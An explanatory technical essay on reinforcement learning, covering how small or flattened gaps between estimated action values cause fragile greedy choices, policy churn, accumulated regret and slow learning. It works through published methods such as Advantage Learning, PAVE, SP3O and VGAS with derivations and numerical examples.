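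da*/ds = −(∂²Q̂/∂s∂a) / (∂²Q̂/∂a²)

The numerator is how quickly the slope changes with the state, and the denominator is the curvature of the peak. If the numerator is never larger than M in size and the curvature is always at least μ in size, a small change in the state moves the action by at most M/μ times as much. This bound goes to infinity as the peak becomes flat. The formula depends on the critic's estimated values, so it applies whether or not the true values are also flat.

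It also requires the critic to have a proper peak, which many critics lack. Lee and colleagues trained TD3, a standard algorithm that improves a policy by following the critic's gradient, on six simulated control tasks. In five of the six, the critic curved downwards in every direction at only 14–47% of the states and actions they checked. They therefore treat M/μ as a guide to better training rather than a guarantee.

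Their method, PAVE, adds three penalties when training the critic. The first applies when a slight disturbance to the state changes the slope, and the second when the slope changes between consecutive moments. Estimates that were flat everywhere would avoid both penalties but make the choice more sensitive, so the third applies when the estimates have too little downward curvature.

The results on Walker, in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to walk, support this reasoning. TD3 earned an average return of 4,834. With the first two penalties, the robot moved more smoothly, but its return was 4,648. Adding the curvature penalty made the movement smoother still and raised the return to 5,563. Each average comes from only five runs, but the last increase is about twice the typical spread between runs. Of five methods, PAVE produced the smoothest control on all six tasks when added to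 TD3, but on only two when added to SAC, another standard algorithm.

On Pendulum, the task of swinging up and balancing a pole, PAVE reduced the jerkiness score from 1.59 to 0.35 while the return hardly changed, from −168.7 to −167.6. Most of the jerky movement had barely reduced the reward, as one would expect if the true values near the peak were nearly flat. On a real machine, such movement could still waste energy and wear out the motors, but the regret includes that damage only if the reward does.

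### Policy churn

If small gaps make the greedy choice fragile, it should keep changing while the critic learns. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues measured this in agents that play Atari games in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022). A single network update typically changed the greedy action in about 10% of states. More than 50 practitioners had guessed how many updates a change of that size would take, and their median guess was 1,000. A full training run has about ten million updates, so at this rate the greedy action in an average state changes about a million times.

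Much of this churn seems harmless. Late in training on Pong, when the agent's score had stopped changing, each update still changed the greedy action in about 5% of states. Schaul and colleagues point out that many different policies can earn the same return. For example, a character that is falling may not respond to the controls, and moving up then left may lead to the same place as moving left then up.

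Most switches were between actions that do different things, and giving the agents redundant buttons made little difference, so buttons with identical effects don't explain most of the churn. Actions with different effects can still have almost the same value. In Pong, for example, it may hardly matter which way the paddle moves while the ball is far away.

To test whether small gaps contribute to churn, Schaul and colleagues used Advantage Learning, a training method that widens the gaps by lowering the estimates of actions other than the greedy one. Churn fell substantially. This is good evidence that small gaps contribute, although the method also changes what the network learns in other ways.

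Schaul and colleagues also conclude that churn comes from noisy updates to a deep network, in which each update can affect the estimates for every state and action. Churn stayed high both when the training data no longer changed and when observed returns replaced bootstrapped targets. It dropped sharply when only a linear part of the network could learn.

Churn can even help an agent learn by making it try different actions. Agents like Double DQN usually explore by taking a random action a small fraction of the time, but Double DQN still learned well in many games with no random actions after the start of training. In another test, an older copy of the network chose the actions, which removed much of the churn from the agent's behaviour and sometimes lowered its scores. When Schaul and colleagues removed both the random actions and the churn, performance collapsed in most games. But refreshing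 the older copy about every 1,000 updates preserved most of the benefit, so the agents needed much less churn than they had.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* that even unbiased noise can destabilise training when the gaps between action values are small. The noise changes which actions the agent takes, and therefore which data it learns from next. Regret from a single choice does not include this effect.

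*Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) describes a case in which this feedback did damage. PPO, a widely used algorithm for training policies, was learning to navigate a grid of four rooms, and it updated its policy using early value estimates that contained large errors. The estimates were too high for places the agent rarely visited, and the updates steered the agent away from those places. The agent therefore never collected the data that would have corrected the estimates, and its policy got worse. An algorithm that waited for the value estimates to settle before changing the policy found the best route. This result is the opposite of what Fox and colleagues expect, which is that overrated states attract exploration and their estimates then get corrected.

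Other researchers try to reduce the churn directly. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect of Value and Policy Churn*, observe that changes in the critic and changes in the policy can amplify each other, so their method penalises the changes each update makes to the outputs for a separate batch of states. They report that this also helps the network keep its ability to learn late in training.

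Fragile choices also make separate training runs differ. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti et al., 2026) notes that agents trained in the same way can earn similar returns and still behave differently. Suppose one agent values two actions at 10.01 and 10.00, and another values them at 10.00 and 10.01. If both act greedily, they choose opposite actions. If each instead takes an action with probability proportional to exp(Q̂/α), with α = 0.1, they pick the first action 52.5% and 47.5% of the time, respectively.

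Hussing and colleagues prove a general version of this. If two critics never disagree by more than κα in a state, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies there is at most 2κ. This divergence measures how much two distributions differ. Their algorithm raises α in states where two critics within the same run disagree. Across 18 control tasks, it reduced the divergence between runs by two orders of magnitude and the variance of returns by about half, but it learned somewhat more slowly.

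### Small losses over a long horizon

The action gap measures the cost of one wrong action followed by perfect behaviour. An agent that has chosen wrongly once will not behave perfectly afterwards, because it uses the same critic for its next decision. Its total regret is the discounted sum of the losses from every choice along its path:

total regret = E[ℓ₀ + γℓ₁ + γ²ℓ₂ + …]

where ℓₜ is how much worse the action taken at step t is than the best action, assuming perfect behaviour after that step. Many tiny losses can therefore add up.

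Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, prove a limit on the total. Suppose the agent knows the rules of the task, and its estimate of the best achievable value is never wrong by more than ε in any state. If it always acts greedily, its total regret is at most

2γε/(1 − γ)

The proof starts from the state with the largest total regret, L. The agent preferred its action there to the best one, and its estimates for the next states can each be wrong by up to ε, discounted by γ. So its action is at most 2γε worse than the best one. Regret from the next state onward is at most L, also discounted by γ. Therefore L ≤ 2γε + γL, which rearranges to the bound. When the agent estimates Q directly, the first loss is at most 2ε and the bound becomes 2ε/(1 − γ).

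The first bound is 18ε at γ = 0.9, 198ε at γ = 0.99 and 1,998ε at γ = 0.999. Singh and Yee interpret the bound as a loss of about twice the approximation error at every step.

Few agents would lose as much as the bound allows. To lose that much, an agent has to pass through states where the gap is almost exactly as large as the errors can overcome, and the errors must make the wrong action look better every time. If the gap is larger, the agent chooses correctly, and if it is smaller, the agent loses less with each mistake. In the two-action calculation with s = 0.1, the agent loses an average of 0.024 per choice at the worst possible gap. If it repeats that choice forever with fresh noise, it loses a total of 2.4 at γ = 0.99. The bound for Q with ε = 0.2, which covers about 95% of such errors, is 40.

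Fresh noise is a favourable assumption, though. Once training ends, the critic's errors are fixed, and an agent that returns to the same state makes the same mistake again. Imagine a much longer version of the corridor from the first section, where reaching the exit earns a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99. In a cell with 300 moves to make before the last one, the value is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. Stepping the wrong way delays the reward by two moves, so the gap is

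0.049 × (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 0.001

An error of just over 0.0005 in each of the two estimates is enough to reverse them.

Suppose the critic gets the order wrong in that cell and right everywhere else. An agent that starts there steps back, then forward, then back again, and never reaches the exit. It makes the 0.001 mistake every second step, and the discounted total is

0.001 × (1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) ≈ 0.049

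which is all the value that was available. Singh and Yee's bound for Q allows a loss of about 0.098 here, so this simple example reaches half of the worst case with a single reversed choice. An agent that is still learning might escape, because churn could soon correct the order, and an occasional random action would also get it out. A greedy agent with a fixed critic stays in the loop.

The total loss of 0.049 also looks small, even though the agent has failed completely. Singh and Yee warn that when the only aim is to reach a goal, heavy discounting can make the value of success almost equal to the value of never arriving. A small regret then does not mean the agent nearly succeeded, and they advise choosing rewards and discount factors with this in mind.

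*Adaptive Q-Chunking for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Gireesh, Ju and Wang, 2026) addresses a similar problem in robot tasks where rewards are rare. The robot's critics help decide how many steps of a planned movement it carries out before planning again. Far from any reward, every option has a value close to zero, so the differences between the estimates are mostly network error. Even after correcting for discounting, choosing the highest estimate can systematically favour whichever length the critics happen to overrate. Gireesh and colleagues instead compare each estimate with the usual value of a movement of that length. When there is no real difference, the choice becomes almost random, which they consider better than repeating the same mistake.

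## Why are learned value surfaces often flatter than the truth?

Suppose a critic estimates the values of two actions as 5.01 and 5.00. The small gap may be correct because the choice hardly matters, as when the ball in Pong is far from the paddle. It may also be correct because each action lasts only a moment, so one wrong move loses only 0.01, though an agent that repeats the mistake a thousand times can lose a lot. Or the critic may be wrong, and the true values may be 8 and 2.

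The critic's estimates look the same in all three cases, but an experimenter can distinguish the cases by starting many runs from the same state, forcing each action in turn, then letting the usual policy take over and averaging the returns for each action. If the averages differ between actions by much more than 0.01, the critic is too flat. If they match the critic's estimates, forcing each action for longer shows whether the small losses add up.

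### Why brief actions have small gaps

Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, found that standard deep Q-learning methods often do worse when the agent acts more frequently. An agent that acts 50 times a second should do at least as well as one that acts 10 times a second, because it can react sooner. Baird had explained the problem informally in 1994, and Tallec and colleagues proved his explanation for tasks in which the state changes smoothly.

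Let δt be the time between decisions. While the agent takes action a, the state changes at a rate F(s,a) and reward arrives at a rate r(s,a). With γ as the discount for one second, the value of taking the action for one step is

Q(s,a) = r(s,a)δt + γ^δt · V(s′)

In a short step the state moves by about F(s,a)δt, so V(s′) is about V(s) + V′(s)F(s,a)δt, where V′ is the slope of V. The discount γ^δt is about 1 + δt ln γ. Multiplying out and dropping the terms in δt² gives

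Q(s,a) − V(s) ≈ δt · [r(s,a) + V′(s)F(s,a) + V(s) ln γ]

As δt shrinks, the bracket approaches a fixed number, so the difference between Q and V shrinks in proportion to δt. V(s) also approaches a fixed number, which is the same for every action. Q therefore becomes almost entirely V, and in the limit it contains no information about which action is better.

For example, suppose an agent is 5 metres from a goal and can move towards it or away from it at 1 metre per second. Arriving earns a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9. The value of its position is 0.9⁵, or 0.59, however often it makes decisions. Moving away for one step delays its arrival by 2δt, so the gap is 0.59 × (1 − 0.9^(2δt)). If each estimate has fresh, independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, the results at this distance are:

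| Time between decisions | Action gap | Chance of moving away | Average speed towards the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.112 | 0.004% | 1.00 m/s |
| 0.1 seconds | 0.0123 | 33% | 0.34 m/s |
| 0.01 seconds | 0.00124 | 48% | 0.04 m/s |

At 100 decisions a second, each mistake loses only about 0.001. But the agent moves backward almost as often as forward, so it makes little progress.

### Learning the advantage separately

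Baird's solution was to learn the advantage divided by the time step:

A(s,a) = (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / δt

In the example, this quantity for moving away is −0.112, −0.123 and −0.124 at the three time steps. It approaches a fixed value, so an error of 0.02 no longer hides it.

Dividing a finished set of Q estimates by δt would achieve nothing, because the errors would grow by the same factor. The critic has to learn V and A as separate outputs and combine them:

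Q̂(s,a) = V̂(s) + δt · Â(s,a)

When δt is 0.01, an error of 0.02 in Â changes Q̂ by only 0.0002. An error in V̂ can be much larger, but it is the same for every action in a given state, so it does not affect their order.

This split is ambiguous because raising Â for every action and lowering V̂ to compensate leaves Q̂ unchanged. Tallec and colleagues remove the ambiguity by subtracting the network's output for the greedy action from its output for each action, which fixes the greedy action's advantage at zero. They also reduce the learning rates in proportion to δt. If the rates shrink more slowly than δt, the network's parameters can grow without limit in an arbitrarily short time.

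Exploration also has to change when time steps are short. An agent that occasionally picks a random action explores very little, because these brief random moves average out. Tallec and colleagues instead use noise that drifts slowly, so the agent keeps deviating in the same direction for a while.

They compared their method with DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, on five simulated control tasks with five runs each. Their method performed reasonably at every time step on Pendulum, BipedalWalker and Ant. DDPG got worse with shorter steps on Ant and Half-Cheetah and became more erratic on Pendulum. The Cartpole results were too noisy to interpret. On Half-Cheetah, the new method's performance still seemed to depend on the time step. The proof assumes that V changes smoothly with the state, which may not hold for Half-Cheetah because the simulated animal can learn to move on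 its head or its back.

Some agents learn the whole distribution of possible returns rather than just its mean. Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues (2024), in *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, show that in tasks with randomness, the differences between actions' return distributions can shrink in proportion to √δt, where δt is the length of a time step, while the differences between their means shrink in proportion to δt. If steps become 100 times shorter, the distributions may still differ by a tenth as much as before, but the means differ by only a hundredth as much. Most of the remaining difference is irrelevant to an agent that chooses by the mean. Dividing everything by δt doesn't solve the problem, because differences that shrink only as √δt would then grow without limit.

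### Training methods that widen the gap

Another approach is to change what the critic learns so that worse actions get lower estimates. Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, illustrate this with an agent that has an endless supply of cake. Eating cake earns a reward of 1, but half the time it sends the agent to a bad state forever. Abstaining earns nothing and changes nothing. If γ = 0.9 and the bad state is worth −2.44, then eating once and abstaining ever after is worth

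1 + 0.9 × (½ × 0 + ½ × −2.44) = −0.1

Abstaining is worth 0, so the gap is 0.1. But an agent whose estimates are wrong by a little more than this will eat the cake every time, not just once. Always eating is worth −0.1/(1 − 0.45), or about −0.18. Bellemare and colleagues therefore change the training target. When an action leaves the agent in the same state, they compute the target as if the agent will repeat that action. The estimate for eating then falls to −0.18, which almost doubles the gap.

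Few agents return to exactly the same state, but many critics treat similar states as one. In a simulated bicycle task, the agent acted 100 times a second, and the critic used a coarse grid over six measurements. A grid cell covered a tenth of a full turn relative to the goal, but a single step usually turned the bicycle by less than a two-thousandth of a full turn, so the agent nearly always stayed in the same cell. Early in training, the ordinary method produced policies that circled the goal forever, while the new method soon learned to ride to it.

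Advantage Learning, which reduced policy churn in the Atari experiments described earlier, works without any need to recognise a repeated state. It lowers the usual target by a fraction α of the current gap:

new target = usual target − α[V̂(s) − Q̂(s,a)]

where V̂(s) is the highest estimate in the state. If the usual gap is D and the new one is D′, training settles where D′ = D + αD′, so D′ = D/(1 − α). With α = 0.9, every gap becomes ten times as large. The resulting numbers are no longer the true values of the worse actions, but a greedy agent needs only their order.

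Bellemare and colleagues prove that a family of such changes is safe when the critic can store values exactly, though the proof does not cover neural networks. The new target must never exceed the usual one or fall below it by more than α times the current gap, with α below 1. Training may at first lower the estimate for the truly best action, but that estimate eventually recovers.

With neural networks, Advantage Learning scored significantly higher than DQN on 37 of 60 Atari games and significantly lower on one. Wider gaps between action values may be only part of the reason. In Space Invaders, Advantage Learning also produced lower, more realistic value estimates, and Bellemare and colleagues suspect that it reduces overestimation, which is greatest when the estimates for different actions are close together.

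### Does the size of the gap matter?

van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that variation in the gap between states does more damage than small gaps. They studied a chain of 50 states in which moving left is always best, whatever the discount factor. Their critic used features that each covered several neighbouring states, so training on one state also changed the estimates for others. It could represent the true values exactly, yet it failed to find the right policy once the discount factor dropped below a threshold. Wider features made the threshold higher, while a table with a separate entry for each state worked at every discount factor.

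A lower discount factor makes the gaps smaller, but changing their absolute or relative size had little effect on the results. The researchers made every gap 100 times larger by multiplying all the rewards by 100. They also made the gaps much smaller relative to the values by adding 100 to all the values.

Multiplying the rewards also multiplies the errors of a critic like this one, so the first test rules out only the absolute size of the gap as the cause. The gap could still be too small relative to the error, and that ratio determined the chance of a wrong choice in the earlier calculations.

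van Seijen and colleagues explain the failure by how much the gaps differ along the chain. If moves always succeed and γ = 0.5, the gap in a state 40 moves further from the reward is about a trillionth as large. If γ = 0.99, it is still two-thirds as large. They suggest that training on squared error tends to produce errors of similar size in every state. An error that is harmless near the reward can then hide the gap completely further away.

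One remedy is to learn the logarithm of the value. In this simple version of the chain, a step the wrong way always multiplies the value by γ², so the gap between the logarithms for the right and wrong steps is the same in every state. A small constant keeps the logarithm finite when a value is zero, and separate estimates handle positive and negative rewards. The method performed well on the chain at every discount factor tested.

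A version for Atari also did well, but with a discount factor of 0.96, close to the 0.99 that suited DQN. Much lower discount factors did not improve it further, and van Seijen and colleagues suspect that other effects contributed to its success. The evidence that variation is the main problem therefore comes mostly from the chain.

Advantage Learning multiplies every gap between action values by the same factor, which leaves their relative sizes unchanged, but it still helped on many Atari games. This could be because the gaps grew more than the errors did or because overestimation fell.

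### Flat critics in language models

Critics can also miss large, real differences in value. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found this "value flattening" while training language models to solve maths problems. The model writes a solution one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and receives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, with no discounting.

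The value of a partial solution is then the probability that the model will finish it correctly. Adding a token before the end earns no reward, so the value of choosing that token equals the value of the longer text. The token's advantage is therefore the change in V from one position to the next, and a critic whose estimates stay flat along a solution implies that no token in it made much difference.

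To measure the true values, Li and colleagues took 64 solutions and stopped each one at 19 evenly spaced points. From each point, they had the model finish the solution between 128 and 256 times and counted how often it succeeded. The sampling error was at most about 6 percentage points. The success rate often jumped between neighbouring points, while the critic's estimate barely changed or moved in the opposite direction.

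The same thing happened throughout training, in both correct and incorrect solutions. Li and colleagues chose example solutions with large jumps, but they found the same mismatch when they compared changes between neighbouring points.

A test based on averages could easily miss this flatness. During PPO training, the critic's average estimate for each solution got better at separating correct solutions from incorrect ones, while its estimates varied less within each solution.

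### Why these critics become flat

Part of the explanation lies in the training target. The critic in these experiments learns from the final reward R, which is the same at every position in a solution. If its estimates at T positions are v₁ to v_T, with mean v̄, the average squared error is

(1/T) Σ(vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ(vₜ − v̄)²

The error vₜ − R equals (vₜ − v̄) + (v̄ − R), where v̄ is the average estimate within the solution. When we square this and average over the solution, the cross terms cancel because the deviations from the mean add up to zero. This leaves (v̄ − R)², which depends only on the average estimate, plus the variance of the estimates. A flatter set of estimates with the same average therefore always has a lower mean squared error.

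Suppose a model has a 0.5 chance of solving a problem. It then takes a key step, which is equally likely to go right or wrong, and its chance becomes 0.9 or 0.1. A perfect critic estimates the chance at one position before the step and one after it. If the step goes right and the final answer is correct, the estimates are 0.5 and 0.9, and the target for both is 1. The average squared error is 0.13, made up of 0.09 from the squared error of the mean estimate and 0.04 from the variance of the two estimates. Changing both estimates to their mean, 0.7, would reduce the error to 0.09, even though both would then be wrong.

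But the critic estimates the value of the starting text before the outcome of the step is determined, so its estimate must be the same either way. Averaged over all outcomes, the correct values have a squared error of 0.17, while an estimate of 0.5 at every position has an error of 0.25. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the critic will learn the correct values, so the variance penalty cannot cause flattening by itself.

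A model rarely generates the same long partial solution twice, so the critic usually trains on a single outcome for each one and has to generalise from similar texts. Neighbouring positions share almost all of their text, and Li and colleagues found that the critic represents them similarly. Training on one position therefore also changes the estimates for its neighbours. Training on every position repeats nearly the same update many times, which can pull the estimates together.

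They also tested a critic on FrozenLake, a maze on slippery ice where the agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. The true value of each square is the probability of reaching the goal from there. As the maze grew, the critic's estimates became smoother and less accurate, so flattening is not limited to language models. But the training settings stayed the same while the number of squares increased, so we can't tell from this test whether the variance penalty, similar updates or too little training caused the flattening.

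### How a flat critic affects PPO

PPO samples responses from the current policy and uses the critic to determine how much to raise or lower each token's probability. It never searches for the action with the highest estimated value, so the optimizer's curse does not arise, and a flat critic does not lead to bad choices in the way it could for a greedy agent.

In Li and colleagues' experiments, the weight on each token is R minus the critic's estimate just before it. In the example above, when a solution is correct and the key step went right, accurate values give a weight of 0.5 to tokens up to and including the key step, and 0.1 to later tokens. A critic that stays at 0.5 gives every token a weight of 0.5, so training reinforces the later tokens five times as strongly as it should.

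These errors cancel over enough samples, because subtracting any number that doesn't depend on the chosen token leaves the expected update unchanged. In a limited batch, they add noise. PPO also makes several updates from each batch and limits how far they can change the policy, so the errors can affect which updates it cuts off. They are likely to make learning slower and less stable.

Li and colleagues' remedy, SP3O, trains the critic at only three positions in each solution, at 30%, 60% and 90% of its length, plus a fourth at 95% for solutions of at least 6,144 tokens. The critic still produces an estimate at every position. Its squared error fell by 36%, 11% and 21% at the 30%, 60% and 90% points, which are the same positions SP3O trains on. In the illustrated solutions, the critic also follows changes elsewhere more closely.

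The trained models improved as well. The table gives average benchmark scores, in percent, and includes GRPO, a widely used method that has no critic:

| Model and benchmarks | PPO | GRPO | SP3O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 37.6 | 39.3 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, general reasoning | 52.0 | 56.4 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 48.5 | 47.9 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, general reasoning | 64.4 | 64.9 | 66.4 |

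The improvement was much larger for the smaller model, and it did not extend to every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of science and maths problems, the larger model scored 47.4% with SP3O and 48.8% with ordinary PPO.

Further tests on the smaller model make the explanation less certain. Training at three, four or eight positions worked better than PPO, while training at 16 or 64 gave results close to PPO's, as expected if too many similar updates cause flattening. But three randomly placed positions scored only 36.6% on mathematics, slightly below PPO. The explanation predicts that random positions would also help, because they limit the variance penalty just as much as fixed ones and are usually hundreds of tokens apart in a long solution.

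Covering the end of the solution seems to matter too. Removing the extra position at 95% lowered the score from 45.6% to 44.1% and raised the rate of repetitive text from 1.1% to 18.3%. SP3O clearly helped, but less flattening may be only part of the reason.

### When caution flattens the critic

Flat estimates do more direct harm when an agent uses them to choose actions. In *VGAS*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied a robot model that proposes short sequences of movements from camera images and written instructions. They trained it on only five demonstrations per task. It usually reached for the right object but often missed slightly, so they added a critic and used best-of-N to choose among the proposed sequences.

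Across four groups of simulated tasks, adding an ordinary critic lowered the robot's success rate from 39.8% to 37.9%. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to the critic overrating actions that differed slightly from the demonstrations.

A common remedy is conservative training, which lowers the estimates for actions that are missing from the data. This raised success to 42.2%, but it also pushed the estimates for most proposals, including near misses and clear failures, down to a similar level. The flattened critic was still better than no critic, but it ranked proposals poorly, and choosing the highest estimate brought only a small gain.

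Shrinking every value estimate by the same factor would not change which action is chosen. Conservative training does harm when it removes the real differences in value between actions but leaves enough error to change their ranking.

VGAS adds a slope to the critic's estimates. During training, the target for an alternative sequence is

y − β × (distance from the demonstrated sequence)²

where y is the usual TD target for the demonstration and β sets how steeply the values fall. Errors in the robot hand's position count five times as much as errors in its rotation or grip. A second part of the training makes the critic reproduce the differences between pairs of sequences, which directly helps it rank them.

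The robot's success rate rose to 49.0%. A conservative critic with the same network design reached 41.8%, so a better network does not explain the gain. Success fell to 36.4% without the distance-based training, but only to 45.5% without TD learning.

Most of the improvement therefore came from the assumption that sequences closer to the demonstration are better, rather than from rewards. This is sensible when the robot has to copy a precise movement, but it would penalise a good solution that looks different. Xu and colleagues also report that, on new examples, their critic was better at picking the proposal closest to an expert's movement. That test measures much the same thing as what the critic was trained to do, so the success rates are stronger evidence.

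### A flat objective can slow learning without changing the ranking

A reward model can slow down training even when it ranks every response correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to low reward variance, which means that the scores differ little among the responses the policy is likely to write. Small changes to the policy then barely change its average score, so the training objective is almost flat and its gradient is weak.

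Suppose a policy is equally likely to write three responses, which score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. If the policy has one adjustable number per response, the gradient for each number is the response's probability multiplied by the difference between its score and the average score. For the best response, this is ⅓ × 0.4, or about 0.133. If the scores were 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, the order would be the same, but the gradient would be only about 0.0033, 40 times smaller.

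Best-of-N would pick the same response in both cases. Razin and colleagues show that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always optimal for best-of-N. The harm here therefore differs from the harm to the robot, whose critic no longer ranked the proposals reliably.

Multiplying the second set of scores by 40 would solve the problem in this example. But a reward model can use most of its range on responses the policy rarely writes, leaving little difference between the scores of likely ones. The same reward model can therefore improve one policy quickly and another slowly. Razin and colleagues prove that the minimum time needed to improve the expected reward by a given amount grows as the variance to the power of −1/3. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum becomes ten times longer.

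They tested this by training a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a high-quality reward model instead of human judgement as the true reward. They put all the reward models on the same scale so that differing units could not explain the results. One reward model ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of only 0.11. Five others ranked 59–66% of the policy's own responses correctly, with variances between 0.31 and 0.63.

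The true reward rose much more slowly under the perfectly accurate model than under the less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the less accurate reward models worked better than training directly on the true reward, which had a variance of 0.26. With longer training, the true reward stopped rising sooner under the less accurate models and sometimes fell.

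## What happens when the critic is noisier about some actions than others?

Most of the calculations so far assumed the same amount of noise for every action. A real critic estimates the values of some actions much more accurately than others, and choosing the highest estimate then favours the actions with the least accurate estimates. A bad action can be chosen if its estimate is far too high, but an estimate that is far too low has no effect, because the action should have been rejected anyway. This happens even if the errors average out to zero.

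Suppose an agent has fifty sound actions, each worth 1, and the critic's noise on them has a standard deviation of 0.01. It also has k bad actions worth 0, on which the noise is 0.5. All the errors are unbiased, independent and normally distributed. The highest estimate among the sound actions averages about 1.02, so a bad action has to be overrated by slightly more than two standard deviations to beat it. Each bad action does this about 2% of the time, and the chance that at least one of them does is roughly 1 − (1 − 0.0204)^k:

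| Bad actions k | Chance of choosing a bad one | Average true value, greedy choice | Average true value, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 19% | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 64% | 0.36 | 0.50 |

With 50 bad actions, the agent would do better picking at random than maximising the critic's estimates, even though those estimates are almost exact for the sound actions.

The near-equal values among the sound actions do no harm here. Noise determines which of the fifty has the highest estimate, but they are all worth 1. If their true values ranged from 0.99 to 1, choosing the wrong sound action would lose at most 0.01. Having many sound actions helps slightly, because a bad action's estimate is less likely to exceed the highest of fifty estimates than a single estimate. With one sound action instead of fifty, the chance of choosing one of the 50 bad actions rises from 64%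 to 68%.

Adding noise to the critic's estimates of the sound actions can improve the agent's choice. If the noise on those estimates were also 0.5, the highest of them would average about 2.1, and the chance of choosing one of the 50 bad actions would fall from 64% to about 0.2%. The agent would then overrate its choice by about 1.1 but lose only 0.002 on average, so the large losses in the table come from the noise being uneven.

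### More candidates can lower the true value

*Visual demonstration of Optimizer's curse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, simulates a similar problem. A trader has to pick a time in the month to sell some stock. Each time the trader presses a button, a computer picks a random moment and predicts the profit from selling then. After several presses, the trader sells at the moment with the highest predicted profit.

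When the predictions are exact, more presses bring the average profit closer to the maximum. The post then adds unbiased noise that grows with time, because distant events are harder to predict. Over 1,000 simulated runs, the chosen times fall into two clusters, one near the true peak and one in the noisy region. With this noise, more presses lower the average profit, and eventually the trader does worse than if they chose a time at random.

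Each press gives a prediction for a new moment, so it adds another candidate without making any existing prediction more accurate. Averaging many predictions for the same moment would reduce the noise.

The sound and bad actions from the earlier example behave the same way. Suppose the agent draws N candidates from a large pool in which half the actions are sound and half are bad, then takes the one with the highest estimate:

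| Candidates N | Average true value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.90 |
| 16 | 0.84 |
| 64 | 0.52 |
| 256 | 0.08 |

The first few draws help because they make it likely that at least one candidate is sound. After that, another sound candidate adds almost nothing, while each additional bad one has a 2% chance of being chosen.

The post also tests a Bayesian method. The trader first assumes that profit has a single smooth peak and that very high peaks are unlikely, then updates these beliefs after each prediction. With this method, more predictions raise the average profit again, even though none of the trader's hypotheses exactly matches the process that generates the predictions. The assumption of a single peak helps a lot, because it lets the trader use accurate predictions early in the month as evidence against a high but noisy one later.

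### Noise that grows towards the edges

Zou and colleagues ran a second simulation for CARE-VI, in which the critics are noisier about more extreme actions. An action a is again a number between −1 and 1, and the noise in its estimate has a standard deviation of

0.04 + 0.25|a|

which is 0.04 in the middle of the range and 0.29 at either end. They tested three true value functions:

| Shape | True value of action a | Range of true values |
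|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1 − 0.1a² | 0.9 to 1 |
| Two peaks | the larger of exp(−30(a − 0.2)²) and 0.9 exp(−30(a + 0.6)²) | about 0 to 1 |
| Sharp | exp(−50a²) | about 0 to 1 |

Each trial starts from a base action, usually near the middle, and generates 64 candidates by adding random changes to it. A rule then picks a candidate and estimates how much better it is than the base action. In CARE-VI, a gain of this kind goes into the critic's training target. Zou and colleagues call the result a false enhancement when the estimated gain is positive but the true gain is negative. They ran 5,000 trials for each value function and compared three rules:

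- The simplest rule takes the candidate with the highest estimate from one critic and counts the whole estimated gain.
- The conservative rule ranks candidates by the average of two critics minus their disagreement, and also counts the whole gain.
- The risk-aware rule keeps up to eight leading candidates, consults a third critic, caps the chosen candidate's value at the average of the first two, and counts less of the gain when the critics disagree.

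On all three value functions, the simplest rule produced the most false enhancements and the risk-aware rule the fewest. Giving a gain less weight cannot turn it into a loss, so the lower rate must come from how the risk-aware rule picks and values candidates. The reduced weight limits how much each remaining mistake affects training.

The rule with fewer false enhancements did not always choose better actions. With two peaks and with the sharp peak, the conservative rule had a larger average true gain than the risk-aware rule, even though it made more false enhancements. This can happen because the false enhancement rate counts a loss of 0.001 the same as a loss of 0.9.

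This matters most for the flat function. Its true values span only 0.1, while the noise at the ends of the range is almost three times that. An action at either end is worth 0.9, but its estimate exceeds 1.1 about 25% of the time, compared with about 0.6% for the best action, which is in the middle and worth 1. The simplest rule is therefore strongly biased towards the ends of the range, but this never loses more than 0.1.

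That limit applies to the regret from one choice. The chosen action's estimated value can still be too high by several tenths, which matters if that estimate is used in the training target.

With the sharp peak, a single mistake can lose almost the full value of 1, but mistakes are also less likely. An action at the end of the range is worth almost nothing, so its estimate has to be about 3.4 standard deviations too high to reach 1.

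### Actions with little data

The critic can be noisier about some actions simply because they appear less often in the data. If each reward has a standard deviation of 1, the average of n rewards has a standard deviation of 1/√n. That standard deviation is 0.1 for an action tried 100 times and 1 for an action tried once.

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, illustrate the danger with a one-step decision. The best action always pays 0.5. Each of the others pays 1 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise, so its expected payoff is 0.25. If the dataset contains only one trial of a bad action and that trial paid 1, the action's average is 1 and it becomes the greedy choice.

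With ten bad actions tried once each, at least one gives a reward of 1 about 94% of the time, and the agent loses 0.236 on average. More trials of the best action would not help, because the critic's estimate of its value is already exact. A hundred trials of each bad action would almost eliminate the mistake.

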